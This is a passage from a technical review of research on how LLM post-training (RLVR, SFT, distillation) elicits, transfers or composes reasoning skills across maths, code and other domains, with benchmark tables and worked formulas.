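Training can also give a model a new ability. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Unlike the versions trained by RLVR, it solved clearly more problems than the base model whether it had one attempt or many, most likely because the worked solutions contained methods that the smaller model would almost never have tried by itself.

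The separate-skills argument depends on gains in which the added training built the ability. To show that it did, an experimenter should establish that the model almost never solved the problem beforehand, even with many attempts, example answers in the prompt and lenient scoring. Even then, what the model learned may help with other tasks, so the experimenter still needs to test for transfer.

Reinforcement learning has more difficulty adding abilities, because a model that fails every attempt receives no signal to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason ordinary RLVR stays within the base model's limits. It reports that models trained instead on a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, solved problems that the base model could not.

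A model can become able to solve a problem without learning any new steps. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. The chance of a fully correct solution is $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.004%, and pass@128 is only about 0.5%. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, that chance becomes $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, and pass@128 is practically 100%. By any realistic test, the model has gone from unable to able, although it could already do every step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends this account of RLVR with both theory and experiments. The account fits the shared-parts view well and shows that eliciting small skills can create a larger one.

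Researchers can only guess which small skills an ordinary model started with. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by generating all the training data themselves. At Carnegie Mellon University, they trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on arithmetic problems written as stories, for instance about animals in a zoo. Each problem was a chain of 2 to 10 operations. They then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

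On problems of up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches Yue and colleagues' results. On longer problems, it could also raise pass@128, by up to 42%, when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. These were slightly longer than the problems the model had practised, but it could still sometimes solve them. Training at that length also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. These problems use the same operations in longer chains, so the model was combining skills it already had. In other experiments, models that learned to chain known functions also made gains beyond the base model.

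But the base model did need the parts. In another experiment, the model practised long problems in one kind of story and saw a second kind only in problems with two operations. When the second kind made up 0.1% or less of the first stage of training, reinforcement learning on both kinds did not produce transfer to it. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems of that kind. To detect a gain from combining parts in an ordinary model, an experimenter would test the parts before training and then test combinations that the training left out.

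Zhang, Neubig and Yue also studied mid-training, a stage between general text prediction and reinforcement learning in which the model predicts text closer to the target tasks. With the same total computing power, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. They think mid-training helps explain why Qwen models respond much better to RLVR than Llama models, and they cite work in which Llama models caught up after mid-training on structured reasoning.

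The study's models are tiny and do only one kind of arithmetic, so the thresholds of 1% and 11 to 14 operations probably won't carry over to large models. But the study offers a sensible explanation for the conflicting results. Base models have seen a great deal of standard maths, so RLVR mostly elicits what they already know, and it is more likely to extend their abilities on tasks they have seen less of. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly finds that apparent conflicts often come from differences in how well the base model already suited the task.

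### Training on the test task

A related problem arises when we compare models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) describes how developers use their knowledge of a test to choose training data. For instance, they might add multiple-choice questions because an important test uses them. This gives some models more practice than others, though it isn't cheating, as training on the actual test questions would be.

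Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same training for the task before comparing them. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, newer models had scored higher than older ones trained with similar amounts of computing power. After this added training, old and new models followed the same curve, and scores rose with the computing power used in the first stage of training. The newer models' advantage had come from practice for the test. This fits Millidge's suspicion that Qwen3 beats Llama 2 because of its data, though the experiments are from 2024 and don't cover today's models.

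Before the adjustment, accuracy on MMLU had seemed to "emerge" only in large models, while smaller ones scored close to chance. Once all the models had the same practice, accuracy began to rise at much smaller sizes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that most such cases of emergence disappeared in this way. It seems that many small models had some of the relevant knowledge but couldn't use it in the form the test required. A little task training revealed differences among these models that came mainly from their much broader earlier training.

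### What elicitation means for the separate-skills argument

Even if the 500 Excel tasks a lab bought caused the jump in its model's Excel score, they may not have built the ability. If the base model could already complete most of those tasks once in fifty attempts, the ability came from its earlier, broader training, and the 500 tasks made it reliable. Even a large gain of this kind can't show that narrow training built the skill. This may be partly true of the haggling model, which occasionally made low opening offers before its training.

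Elicitation doesn't refute the separate-skills view either. Web text includes haggling, spreadsheets and number theory, and a base model could have learned each of them separately. Elicitation also doesn't mean that labs can stop buying training tasks. An employer has no use for a model that gets the accounts right one time in fifty. If each ability needs its own training to become reliable, progress will still come task by task, even if the abilities have a common source.

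## Training on one subject and testing on others

On the separate-skills view, a model trained only on maths should get much better at maths and hardly change at programming, law or medicine. The cleanest way to test this is to train several copies of one model by the same method, one on maths, another on code and so on, and give them all the same tests. Researchers can then measure transfer to a subject by comparing the other copies' gains with those of the copy trained on it. If the code copy gains 20 points on code and the maths copy gains 15, maths training raised the code score three quarters as much as code training did.

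Researchers can also download models that other people have trained and compare each with the model it started from. This costs less than training new models and lets them study many more, but the models differ in training data, method and starting point all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference explains a result.

### Released models

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested 18 released models that had gone through reinforcement learning, mostly on maths or code. The 16 benchmarks covered maths, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. On average, the models gained 2.87 points on the kinds of task they had trained on and lost 3.19 points on the others.

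Of the 18 models, eight got worse even in the domain they were trained on, and six improved outside it. Some of the largest changes may have little to do with skill. Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, a model trained on code, gained 30.1 points in its own domain and lost 23.3 elsewhere. Its base model already specialized in programming but solved only 0.5% of MBPP, a set of easy programming problems. The trained version solved 76.8%. The base model probably could write many of these programs but failed to present them in a form the grader accepted.

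Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 released models that do well at maths. They sorted their tests into maths, other reasoning (science, code, planning and healthcare exams) and non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions or answering questions about a conversation. To compare models, they devised a Transferability Index. For each group of tests $g$, they average the proportional gains over the starting model:

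$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{\text{trained}} - R_b^{\text{start}}}{R_b^{\text{start}}}$$

Here $B_g$ is the set of tests in the group and $R_b$ is the score on test $b$. The index divides a group's average gain by the average gain in maths:

$$\text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{maths}}}$$

If maths scores rose by 50% and scores in the other group rose by 10%, the index is 20. A negative index means that scores in the other group fell.

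Huan and colleagues list index scores for nine models trained by SFT and six trained by reinforcement learning. On non-reasoning tasks, all nine SFT models have a negative index, while five of the six reinforcement learning models have a positive one. On other reasoning tasks, eight of the nine SFT models and all six reinforcement learning models have a positive index. So the losses are mostly on non-reasoning tasks, which is a narrower problem than a general failure to transfer.

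The groups differ in their starting models as well as their training method. Seven of the nine SFT models started from a model that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions, whereas all six reinforcement learning models started from a base model. A model that already follows instructions well has less room to improve on such tests and more room to get worse. One pair avoids this problem, because both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and were trained on the same mixed collection of questions. The SFT version scored −56.6 for non-reasoning tasks and the reinforcement learning version scored 38.9, so the training method seems to matter.

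### Maths by imitation and maths by reward

Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment, training Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 maths problems with either SFT or reinforcement learning (RL). For SFT, they used solutions generated by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those that reached the correct answer. They made two SFT versions, one trained on long solutions from the larger model's "thinking" mode and one trained on shorter solutions. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers. The table gives the percentage scores of the base model, the long-solution SFT version and the RL version.

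| Test | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths** | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| **Other reasoning** | | | |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
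| **Non-reasoning** | | | |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

After training only on maths, the RL model improved on all 12 tests. The SFT model did almost as well on three of the maths tests but got worse on seven of the 12 tests, including all four in the non-reasoning group.

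The index makes the RL model's transfer look larger than it is. Its four maths scores rose by 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 176%. On other reasoning tests, its scores rose by 35% in science, 37% in code, 511% in planning and 7% in healthcare, an average of 148%. Since 148 is about 84% of 176, the index should be about 84. Huan and colleagues report 79.6, which doesn't follow from their scores. Most of the 148% average comes from ACPBench, the planning test, where the base model scored so low that any decent score is a large percentage gain. Without ACPBench, the average falls to 26% and the index to 15. The non-reasoning index depends in the same way on CoQA, and falls from 29 to 5 without it.

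The SFT model's printed index for other reasoning is 68.6, the same number as its ACPBench score, which may be a copying error. The formula gives 85.7, slightly more than for the RL model. Without ACPBench, the SFT model's index is about −0.5. The shorter-solution SFT version has the highest index, 741.5, mainly because the formula divides by its maths improvement, which was very small.

Several of the extreme scores look like answer-format problems. The ACPBench questions used here are multiple-choice, and the base model scored 10.7%, which is lower than guessing would normally give. After training, all three versions scored between 65% and 69%, whichever way they had been trained on maths. Most likely, the base model wasn't giving its choice in the expected format, and each kind of training fixed this. On HaluEval, the model has to judge whether content is true or made up, so guessing should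 score about 50%. The SFT model's score of 2.3% suggests that it rarely gave a readable verdict, though we can't tell from this whether it could still recognise false content.

Without ACPBench, the RL model gained 15.1 points in science, 10.9 in code and 2.6 on the healthcare exams. The gain in code is hard to explain if maths and programming are wholly separate skills. The pattern fits the shared-parts view better than the idea of a single general competence, since the model gained least on the healthcare exams, which probably depend more on remembered facts.

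### Changes inside the two kinds of model

Huan and colleagues also measured how much each kind of training had changed the model. One measure, KL divergence, compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to each next token, and is zero if they are identical. On IFEval, it was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the shorter-solution SFT model. On MATH-500, the figures were 0.084 and 0.372. The RL model's token probabilities had therefore changed much less than the SFT model's, even in mathematics, the subject it was trained on.

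The researchers also asked the models to write an e-mail telling a boss that the writer was quitting. They counted the tokens that the base model would have ranked differently and found 14 in the RL model's response and 158 in the SFT model's, which repeatedly used words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The SFT model had learned to deliberate at length over maths, and this habit transferred to the e-mail, where it was unwanted.

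A third measurement supports their explanation less well. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. Huan and colleagues reduced these to two main directions and measured how far training had moved their average position. On maths, it moved 8.5 units in the RL model and about 20 in the SFT models. But on non-reasoning tasks, it moved almost as far in the RL model (36.9 units) as in the long-solution SFT model (38.2), even though the RL model improved on those tasks and the SFT model's average score fell by more than half. So the size of this shift cannot by itself explain why the SFT model got worse.

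The ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* refines the earlier explanation, attributing the better transfer to on-policy training, in which the model learns from text it has just written itself. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, and supervised training can be too, but SFT on another model's solutions is off-policy. It has to raise the probability of many words the model would seldom have chosen, including some that affect only the style and not whether the answer is right.

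*ROSS* (2026) offers some support, because it describes supervised training on a model's own attempts. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters trained this way on maths improved on every code and instruction-following benchmark tested. When the model was instead trained this way on code, one maths score fell by 1.8 points and two others rose by 1.6 and 2.7.

Off-policy SFT doesn't always transfer badly either. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, another ICML 2026 paper, attributes some reported failures to stopping training too early. When models were trained on long worked solutions, their scores in other subjects first dropped, then recovered and improved as training continued. Transfer also depended on the quality of the solutions and the strength of the base model. Huan and colleagues trained their SFT models for only one and a half passes through the data, so they may have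 tested them before scores recovered.

The October 2026 study *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* repeated much of the experiment with the same collection of maths problems and Qwen3-14B-Base, and added Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Both models improved at maths under reinforcement learning, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. SFT generally caused more forgetting, but the advantage of reinforcement learning was far from universal. The SFT version of Qwen beat the RL versions on GPQA-Diamond, while the SFT version of Gemma got worse on everything outside maths. The example solutions came from a Qwen model, so they were probably closer to what the Qwen student would have written anyway.

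### Maths, code and knowledge

The released models in *Breaking Barriers* had been trained on different mixtures of subjects, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions. They trained three copies with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems in a single subject (maths, code or knowledge-intensive reasoning). The table shows some of their results, in percentages.

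| Test | Before | After maths | After code | After knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| MATH-500 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| MBPP (code) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
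| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that maths and code help each other but that neither helps with knowledge-intensive tasks. Among their released models, those trained only on maths improved by an average of 4.8 points on code, and those trained only on code improved by an average of 15.4 points on maths. The 15.4-point average includes Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, whose GSM8K score rose from 11.4% to 80.1%, perhaps because of the same trouble with answers that affected its programming score.

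In the controlled experiment, training on maths raised most of the code scores, but training on code lowered the GSM8K score by 4.7 points and barely changed the MATH-500 score. Code training also had mixed effects on programming tests. It raised the BigCodeBench score by 14 points but lowered the score on HumanEval, another test of writing short programs, by 12 points. The results for law, finance and medicine fit the conclusion that skills are separate better. Law scores hardly moved, finance scores fell, and scores on the two medical tests moved in opposite directions.

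To explain the pattern, Hu and colleagues compared how a model reasons in different subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved up to 100 tasks from each benchmark, and GPT-4o labelled each step of its reasoning by type, such as planning, carrying out an operation or checking. The researchers then measured how much the mix of steps differed between subjects, with zero meaning identical mixes. The difference was 0.18 between maths and code, 0.29 between maths and knowledge-intensive tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-intensive tasks. Maths and code therefore have more of their steps in common than either has with knowledge-intensive tasks, as we would expect on the shared-parts view if those steps are among the parts that training improves.

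The knowledge-trained model fits this account less well. It made statistically significant gains in maths, but its overall score on knowledge-intensive tests fell. Hu and colleagues suggest that the looser reasoning used in law or finance contains the components of maths and code. If so, we might expect the model to improve at code too, but its HumanEval score fell by six points.

Training raised the model's average reward on its practice questions by 71%, but the improvement didn't carry over to the tests that the researchers had put in the same category, "knowledge-intensive reasoning." That category may be a convenient label for tasks that have little in common, and for those tasks the result fits the separate-skills view quite well.

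### Why almost any training improves maths

The small gain in maths from practising knowledge questions is part of a larger pattern. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems in maths, science, logic or puzzles. In the logic problems, the model has to work out which islanders are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. The table gives the gain in percentage points between the first training step and the last.

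| Trained on | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | Knights and knaves | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The MATH-500 column looks like strong evidence for a general competence, because training on knights and knaves helped with maths almost as much as training on maths did. But the last two columns suggest that the same four models learned separate skills. The logic-trained model reached 97.7% on knights and knaves, and no other model got above 33%.

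Yang and colleagues suspect that the base model had seen a lot of maths in pretraining but few puzzles of these kinds. Training on any subject could then bring out maths ability the model already had, while it would have to learn the puzzles from scratch. This would explain both patterns. If so, a 24-point gain from logic problems may not show that logical skills transferred, since random rewards had raised an earlier Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21 points. Training a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on random rewards would have been a good control.

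The science gains are harder to interpret because all four copies began at around 10% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among its four options. The maths-trained model finished at 19.6%, still below chance, and most of its nine-point gain may have come from giving a readable answer more often. Only the science-trained model ended well above chance, at 36.9%.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) also found that maths improved without maths practice. The researchers trained models on ordinary chat requests, using a reward model, a separate network that scores the quality of an answer. These models improved at maths and code nearly as much as models that had practised maths with an automatic checker. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Models got the full improvement on open-ended writing tasks only when they trained on open-ended requests with a reward model.

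In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) looked at whether practice in maths improves anything else. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 maths problems. The models kept improving on maths tests that they hadn't trained on, from grade-school exercises to competition problems. They gained very little on code and science, and the larger models got worse at zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house.

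These results fit the separate-skills view better than any earlier ones, at least for the separation between maths and other subjects. They also count against the idea that negligible transfer is just a weakness of small models, since the largest model had 72 billion parameters. However, *ROSS* found that maths training improved coding in a newer Qwen model about half that size. The two studies used different training methods and model generations, so we can't tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

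Results from training on two subjects in turn suggest that skills are not wholly separate. Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on maths, and its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. When they reversed the order, the science score reached 40.8%, slightly more than with science alone. Training on maths first seems to have helped the model learn science, while training on it afterwards damaged what the model had learned. The two subjects must depend on some of the same weights for this damage to happen.

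Mixing the subjects avoided much of the damage. A model trained on maths, science and logic together scored 95.4% on knights and knaves, compared with 88.1% for one trained on logic alone in the same tests, and it lost only about two points in maths. Cheng et al. (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, also recommend mixed training. On 17 tasks, their two models, trained on data from six domains, beat leading open models trained with reinforcement learning by 7.3% and 7.8%. These results are useful to developers but provide little evidence about transfer, because the models had practised every subject on the test.

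### Passing on maths without maths questions

In August 2026, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, found a more surprising route between subjects. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher. The student writes an answer, and at each token the teacher's probability for that token determines whether training should encourage it:

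$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token the student wrote and $h_t$ is everything before it. Computing $A_t$ doesn't require knowing whether the final answer is right. Suppose the student gave the word "check" a probability of 20% and the teacher would have given it 60%. Then $A_t = \log(0.6/0.2) \approx 1.1$, and the update makes the word more likely. If the teacher would have given it 5%, $A_t$ is about −1.4 and the update makes the word less likely.

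The teachers included models that had become very good at maths through reinforcement learning. When the students answered only code or science questions, their maths scores still rose close to the teacher's level. The improvement extended to maths problems in Chinese and to long problems made by chaining shorter ones. Answering questions about following instructions also gave students some of the teacher's maths ability. Students that answered only maths questions got better at programming.

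Whether the teacher's answers were correct seems to have mattered very little. Maths problems that the teacher failed in all four attempts were as useful as problems it always solved. Even grade-school exercises produced more than 80% of the usual gain. Li and colleagues conclude that the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning rather than its solutions to particular problems.

This transfer worked well mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. With a teacher from a different family, students improved mostly on the subject of the training questions. In one experiment, a very strong maths model from the student's own family taught it science and instruction questions, while a model from another family taught it maths. The student got worse at maths as the researchers added more maths questions, because these replaced questions taught by the same-family model, which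 was easier to learn from.

Students also inherited their teachers' weaknesses. One maths teacher was worse than its student at science, and its lessons lowered the student's science score whether they used maths or science questions. This suggests the student was becoming more like its teacher in every subject at once, rather than simply more capable.

The result is hard to explain on the separate-skills view. If reinforcement learning had stored the teacher's skill at maths in an isolated part of the network, the skill should not have affected the teacher's responses to code, and a student could not have learned it from those responses. A better explanation, which fits the shared-parts view, is that the teacher had acquired habits it used in many subjects, such as planning or checking its work, and the student copied them.

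The result could also fit the general-competence view, but a general improvement should not depend so heavily on the teacher's model family. The students may also have already known the necessary maths, and the teacher's habits may only have helped them use it. Li and colleagues did not test for that.

### Why the experiments disagree

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as transfer. Outside maths, Huan and colleagues tested science, code, planning and several non-reasoning tasks, whereas Tan and colleagues used one test each for code, logic and science. Even when the tests are the same, the result depends on which model the experiment starts with.

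Almost any training can produce large gains across subjects in a base model. Hu and colleagues started with a model that had already learned from long worked solutions and scored 84.2% on MATH-500. Most of the easy improvement had already happened, which may be one reason their gains were only a few points. This starting point is more relevant for estimating what another narrow dataset would add to a finished model. But it also hides the general effects of the earlier training, because the "before" score already includes them.

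Differences in answer format can make transfer appear or disappear. When Hu and colleagues repeated their maths training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its score on MedQA rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. Training on maths problems is unlikely to have added that much medical knowledge to a small model. The model could probably already produce many of the right answers, but in a form that the scoring program missed. After the same kind of training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's score on MedQA fell by 2.8 points. Either result alone would be misleading about how maths training affects medical ability.

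Researchers can separate some of these effects by measuring each stage of training. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes models trained to find counterexamples, which are cases that show a mathematical statement is false. The base model scored 13% on MATH-500, which wasn't part of the training. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%. The researchers attribute part of the first gain to the model learning to follow the answer template, which the base model often ignored. They attribute the ten-point gain from reinforcement learning to transfer.

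Even with format under control, the same maths practice can help one model and harm another. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* proposes a mechanism. On this account, a model first picks a strategy for a problem, such as algebra or trying every case, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning on maths makes the strategies that worked in maths more likely, and this preference spreads to other problems that look similar to the model. In a simplified mathematical model of this process, the chance of picking a suitable strategy for a new problem $x$ after training is

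$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(M \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M \mid x)}{\pi_0(S \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model's probability of picking a strategy, $S$ is the set of strategies that training favoured most for problems like $x$, and $M$ is the set of strategies that would work on $x$.

Suppose the base model tries every case 50% of the time, uses algebra 30% of the time and works backwards 20% of the time. Maths training then eliminates trying every case and keeps the other two strategies in the same proportion. The chance of using algebra doubles from 30% to 30/50, or 60%, which helps on new problems that only algebra can solve. The chance of trying every case falls from 50% to zero, which hurts on problems that require it. Real training wouldn't eliminate a strategy so completely, but the example shows how the same training can help with some tasks and hurt others. The outcome depends partly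 on $\pi_0$, the model's strategy probabilities before training, so training on the same problems could easily affect Qwen and Gemma differently.

To check whether strategies changed, the researchers compared 16 responses from the base Qwen model with 16 from its maths-trained version on each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, although the base model might have produced it with more attempts. In one coding problem, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained version used a faster binary search in 11 of its 16 responses.

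This mechanism is a version of the shared-parts view in which the shared part is a preference for certain methods. It explains losses as well as gains, which the general-competence view has trouble doing. But predicting the result for a particular model requires knowing which methods it already prefers, and those preferences come largely from its first stage of training.

The researchers are mostly guessing here, because Qwen's developers haven't published the models' training text, so Yang and colleagues can't check whether Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on so much more maths than logic. The best evidence that such a difference would matter comes from the tiny models that Zhang, Neubig and Yue built from scratch. In those models, gains from reinforcement learning carried over to a second kind of story only when the first stage of training had included enough stories of that kind. Researchers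 could run the same test on real subjects with a large model whose training data is fully published. They could measure how much maths, law and logic the data contains, train copies of the model on one subject each, and see whether the amount of text on the other subjects predicts which of those scores go up.

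## Whether learned skills combine into new ones

Even if a developer has to train each basic skill separately, a model with a general way of combining skills may be able to do many things that nobody trained it to do. Combining known skills to do something that none of them does alone is called composition. For example, a model that has learned to read invoices, convert currencies and write polite emails might chase a client for an overdue bill in yen without having practised that task.

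The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of skills. From 1,000 skills, the number of different sets of four is

$$\binom{1000}{4} = \frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998 \times 997}{4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} \approx 41.4 \text{ billion}$$

Barber and Denain report that the usual prices for a training task start at $200. At that price, one task for every set would cost more than $8 trillion. So a model that can handle a fair sample of these sets must combine skills in a way that also works on sets it has never practised. Evidence that developers train the basic skills one by one therefore doesn't establish the separate-skills view unless combinations also require their own training.

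### Nested functions

To test whether a model can combine skills, researchers need to know which skills it has and which combinations it has already seen, and with ordinary text they can't know either. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, by writing 25 functions that each change a string of letters in a fixed way. They gave the functions meaningless names so that a model could not guess what each one did.

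One of their problems asks for the result of `func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek")))`. The solver has to work from the inside out. First `func_2` removes the vowels, which leaves "htk". Then `func_14` doubles each letter to give "hhttkk", and `func_10` alternates lower and upper case to give "hHtTkK". The order matters, because swapping the last two functions would give "hhTTkk".

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. In the first, the model read the definition of a single function and worked out what it did to a string. The researchers then deleted the definitions and trained the model to imitate its correct solutions, so it had to remember what all 25 functions did. In the second stage, they split the functions into two groups and trained the model on problems from one group only. They then tested it on problems that nested functions from the other group, which it had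 only used one at a time.

They compared several versions of the second stage. One used RL on single functions, and another used RL on pairs of functions, such as `func_2(func_16(x))`, with a reward for the correct final string. A third trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs, over several rounds. The table gives the percentage of new problems solved.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
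|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25 | near 0 |
| Imitation on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| RL on pairs | 64 | 27 |

When its RL training included pairs of functions, the model also improved from 1% to about 15% on problems with four functions, although it had never practised more than two at a time.

That version reached about 90% accuracy on single functions. If nesting them took no further skill, it should have solved about $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the three-function problems, but it solved almost none. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* attributes gains on long problems to greater reliability at each step, but here greater reliability on single functions was not enough to solve the nested problems.

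Training on pairs didn't make longer problems easy either. The model solved 64% of pairs, which is what we would expect if it got each step right 80% of the time. At that rate, it would solve 51% of three-function problems, nearly twice as many as it did. One reason may be that some functions double or repeat the string, so later steps have more letters to get wrong.

The model's errors also changed. After the first stage of training, it ignored part of the nesting in three-function problems more than half the time. Given "htoek", for example, it changed the case of the letters and stopped at "hToEk". After RL on pairs, it no longer ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was getting one function wrong.

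Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL taught the model a new skill. Yue and colleagues had earlier found that base models catch up with RL-trained models when given many attempts, and Yuan and colleagues ran the same kind of test. The starting model did catch up on problems with one or two functions. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the earlier study found no new abilities because its models could already solve most of the test problems, leaving little for them to learn from RL.

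Elicitation could still explain part of the gain. Llama had almost certainly seen nested functions in ordinary code, and the first stage then trained it on about 116,000 solutions that each used only one function. That may have taught it to stop after one, in which case RL on pairs partly restored an ability it already had. Researchers could check this by giving the original Llama model nested problems with the function definitions in the prompt.

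### From strings to arithmetic

The same study tested whether practice at composing string functions helps with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 99 with 95 − 14 + 18. None of the models were trained on Countdown with RL, but some had learned its basic skills in the first stage.

A model with those basic skills and no string RL solved 17% of three-number problems. A model also trained with RL on single string functions solved 20%, and one trained with RL on both single functions and pairs solved 35%. The model trained on pairs solved about 6% of four-number problems, while the others solved almost none. RL in general can't explain the difference, because the single-function model had RL too. Most likely, the model trained on pairs learned something about working through several connected steps and used it in both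 tasks. On the shared-parts view, composition would be one of the shared parts.

A model that had the string training but hadn't learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that a model must know a task's basic skills before practice at composition can help. They suggest that training on other subjects so often improves maths and code because models learn the basics of both in their first stage of training. But the complete failure is a little suspicious, because an eight-billion-parameter Llama model can add and subtract. The string problems required answers in a different format from Countdown, which may explain some of the failure. The rise from 17% to 35% is safer evidence, because both of those models had learned the basics of Countdown.

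### Leaving out a skill or a route

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (June 2026), Kong, Liu and colleagues used 24 of the same functions to test what happens when RL leaves something out. They also varied the "routing", using ten different rules for which earlier results a step receives. In the "htoek" problem, the third step might receive only the first result, "htk", or the first two joined together, "htkhhttkk".

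The model first imitated solutions to three-step problems and was then trained with RL. On new four-step problems, it scored 4.8% after imitation alone, 14.8% after RL on the separate parts and 42.6% after RL on three-step problems. RL on three-step problems also raised accuracy on single functions by 43.7% compared with imitation alone, although the model had never practised them on their own.

The researchers then removed eight functions from the RL problems, though the model had still seen them in the imitation stage. Its accuracy fell on problems that needed those functions. Adding RL practice on the eight functions in isolation restored some of the lost accuracy, but the gain didn't carry over well to more deeply nested problems. Adding combinations that included the functions restored most of it. The pattern was the same when the researchers removed one routing rule instead. Short combinations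 that used the rule restored more accuracy than long ones.

Kong and colleagues think that imitation doesn't teach a model to separate the steps in a solution. If a step always appears with the same other steps in the examples, the model can't tell what belongs to that step and what belongs to the routine around it. In RL, the model tries many variations and learns from the rewards which of them work. They prove that, under idealised conditions, a new combination will work if training has included each of the local connections in it. If only the connections between pairs of skills mattered, a developer working with 1,000 skills would have to cover about 500,000 pairs instead of 41 billion sets of four.

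The two string studies differ somewhat on how general the ability to combine is. Yuan and colleagues' model could combine functions it had never combined during RL, so its method wasn't tied to particular functions. Kong and colleagues found that a model does better with a function if it has practised that function in some combinations during RL. A new skill may therefore need some practice alongside others before a model can use it freely, but far less than practising every combination would require.

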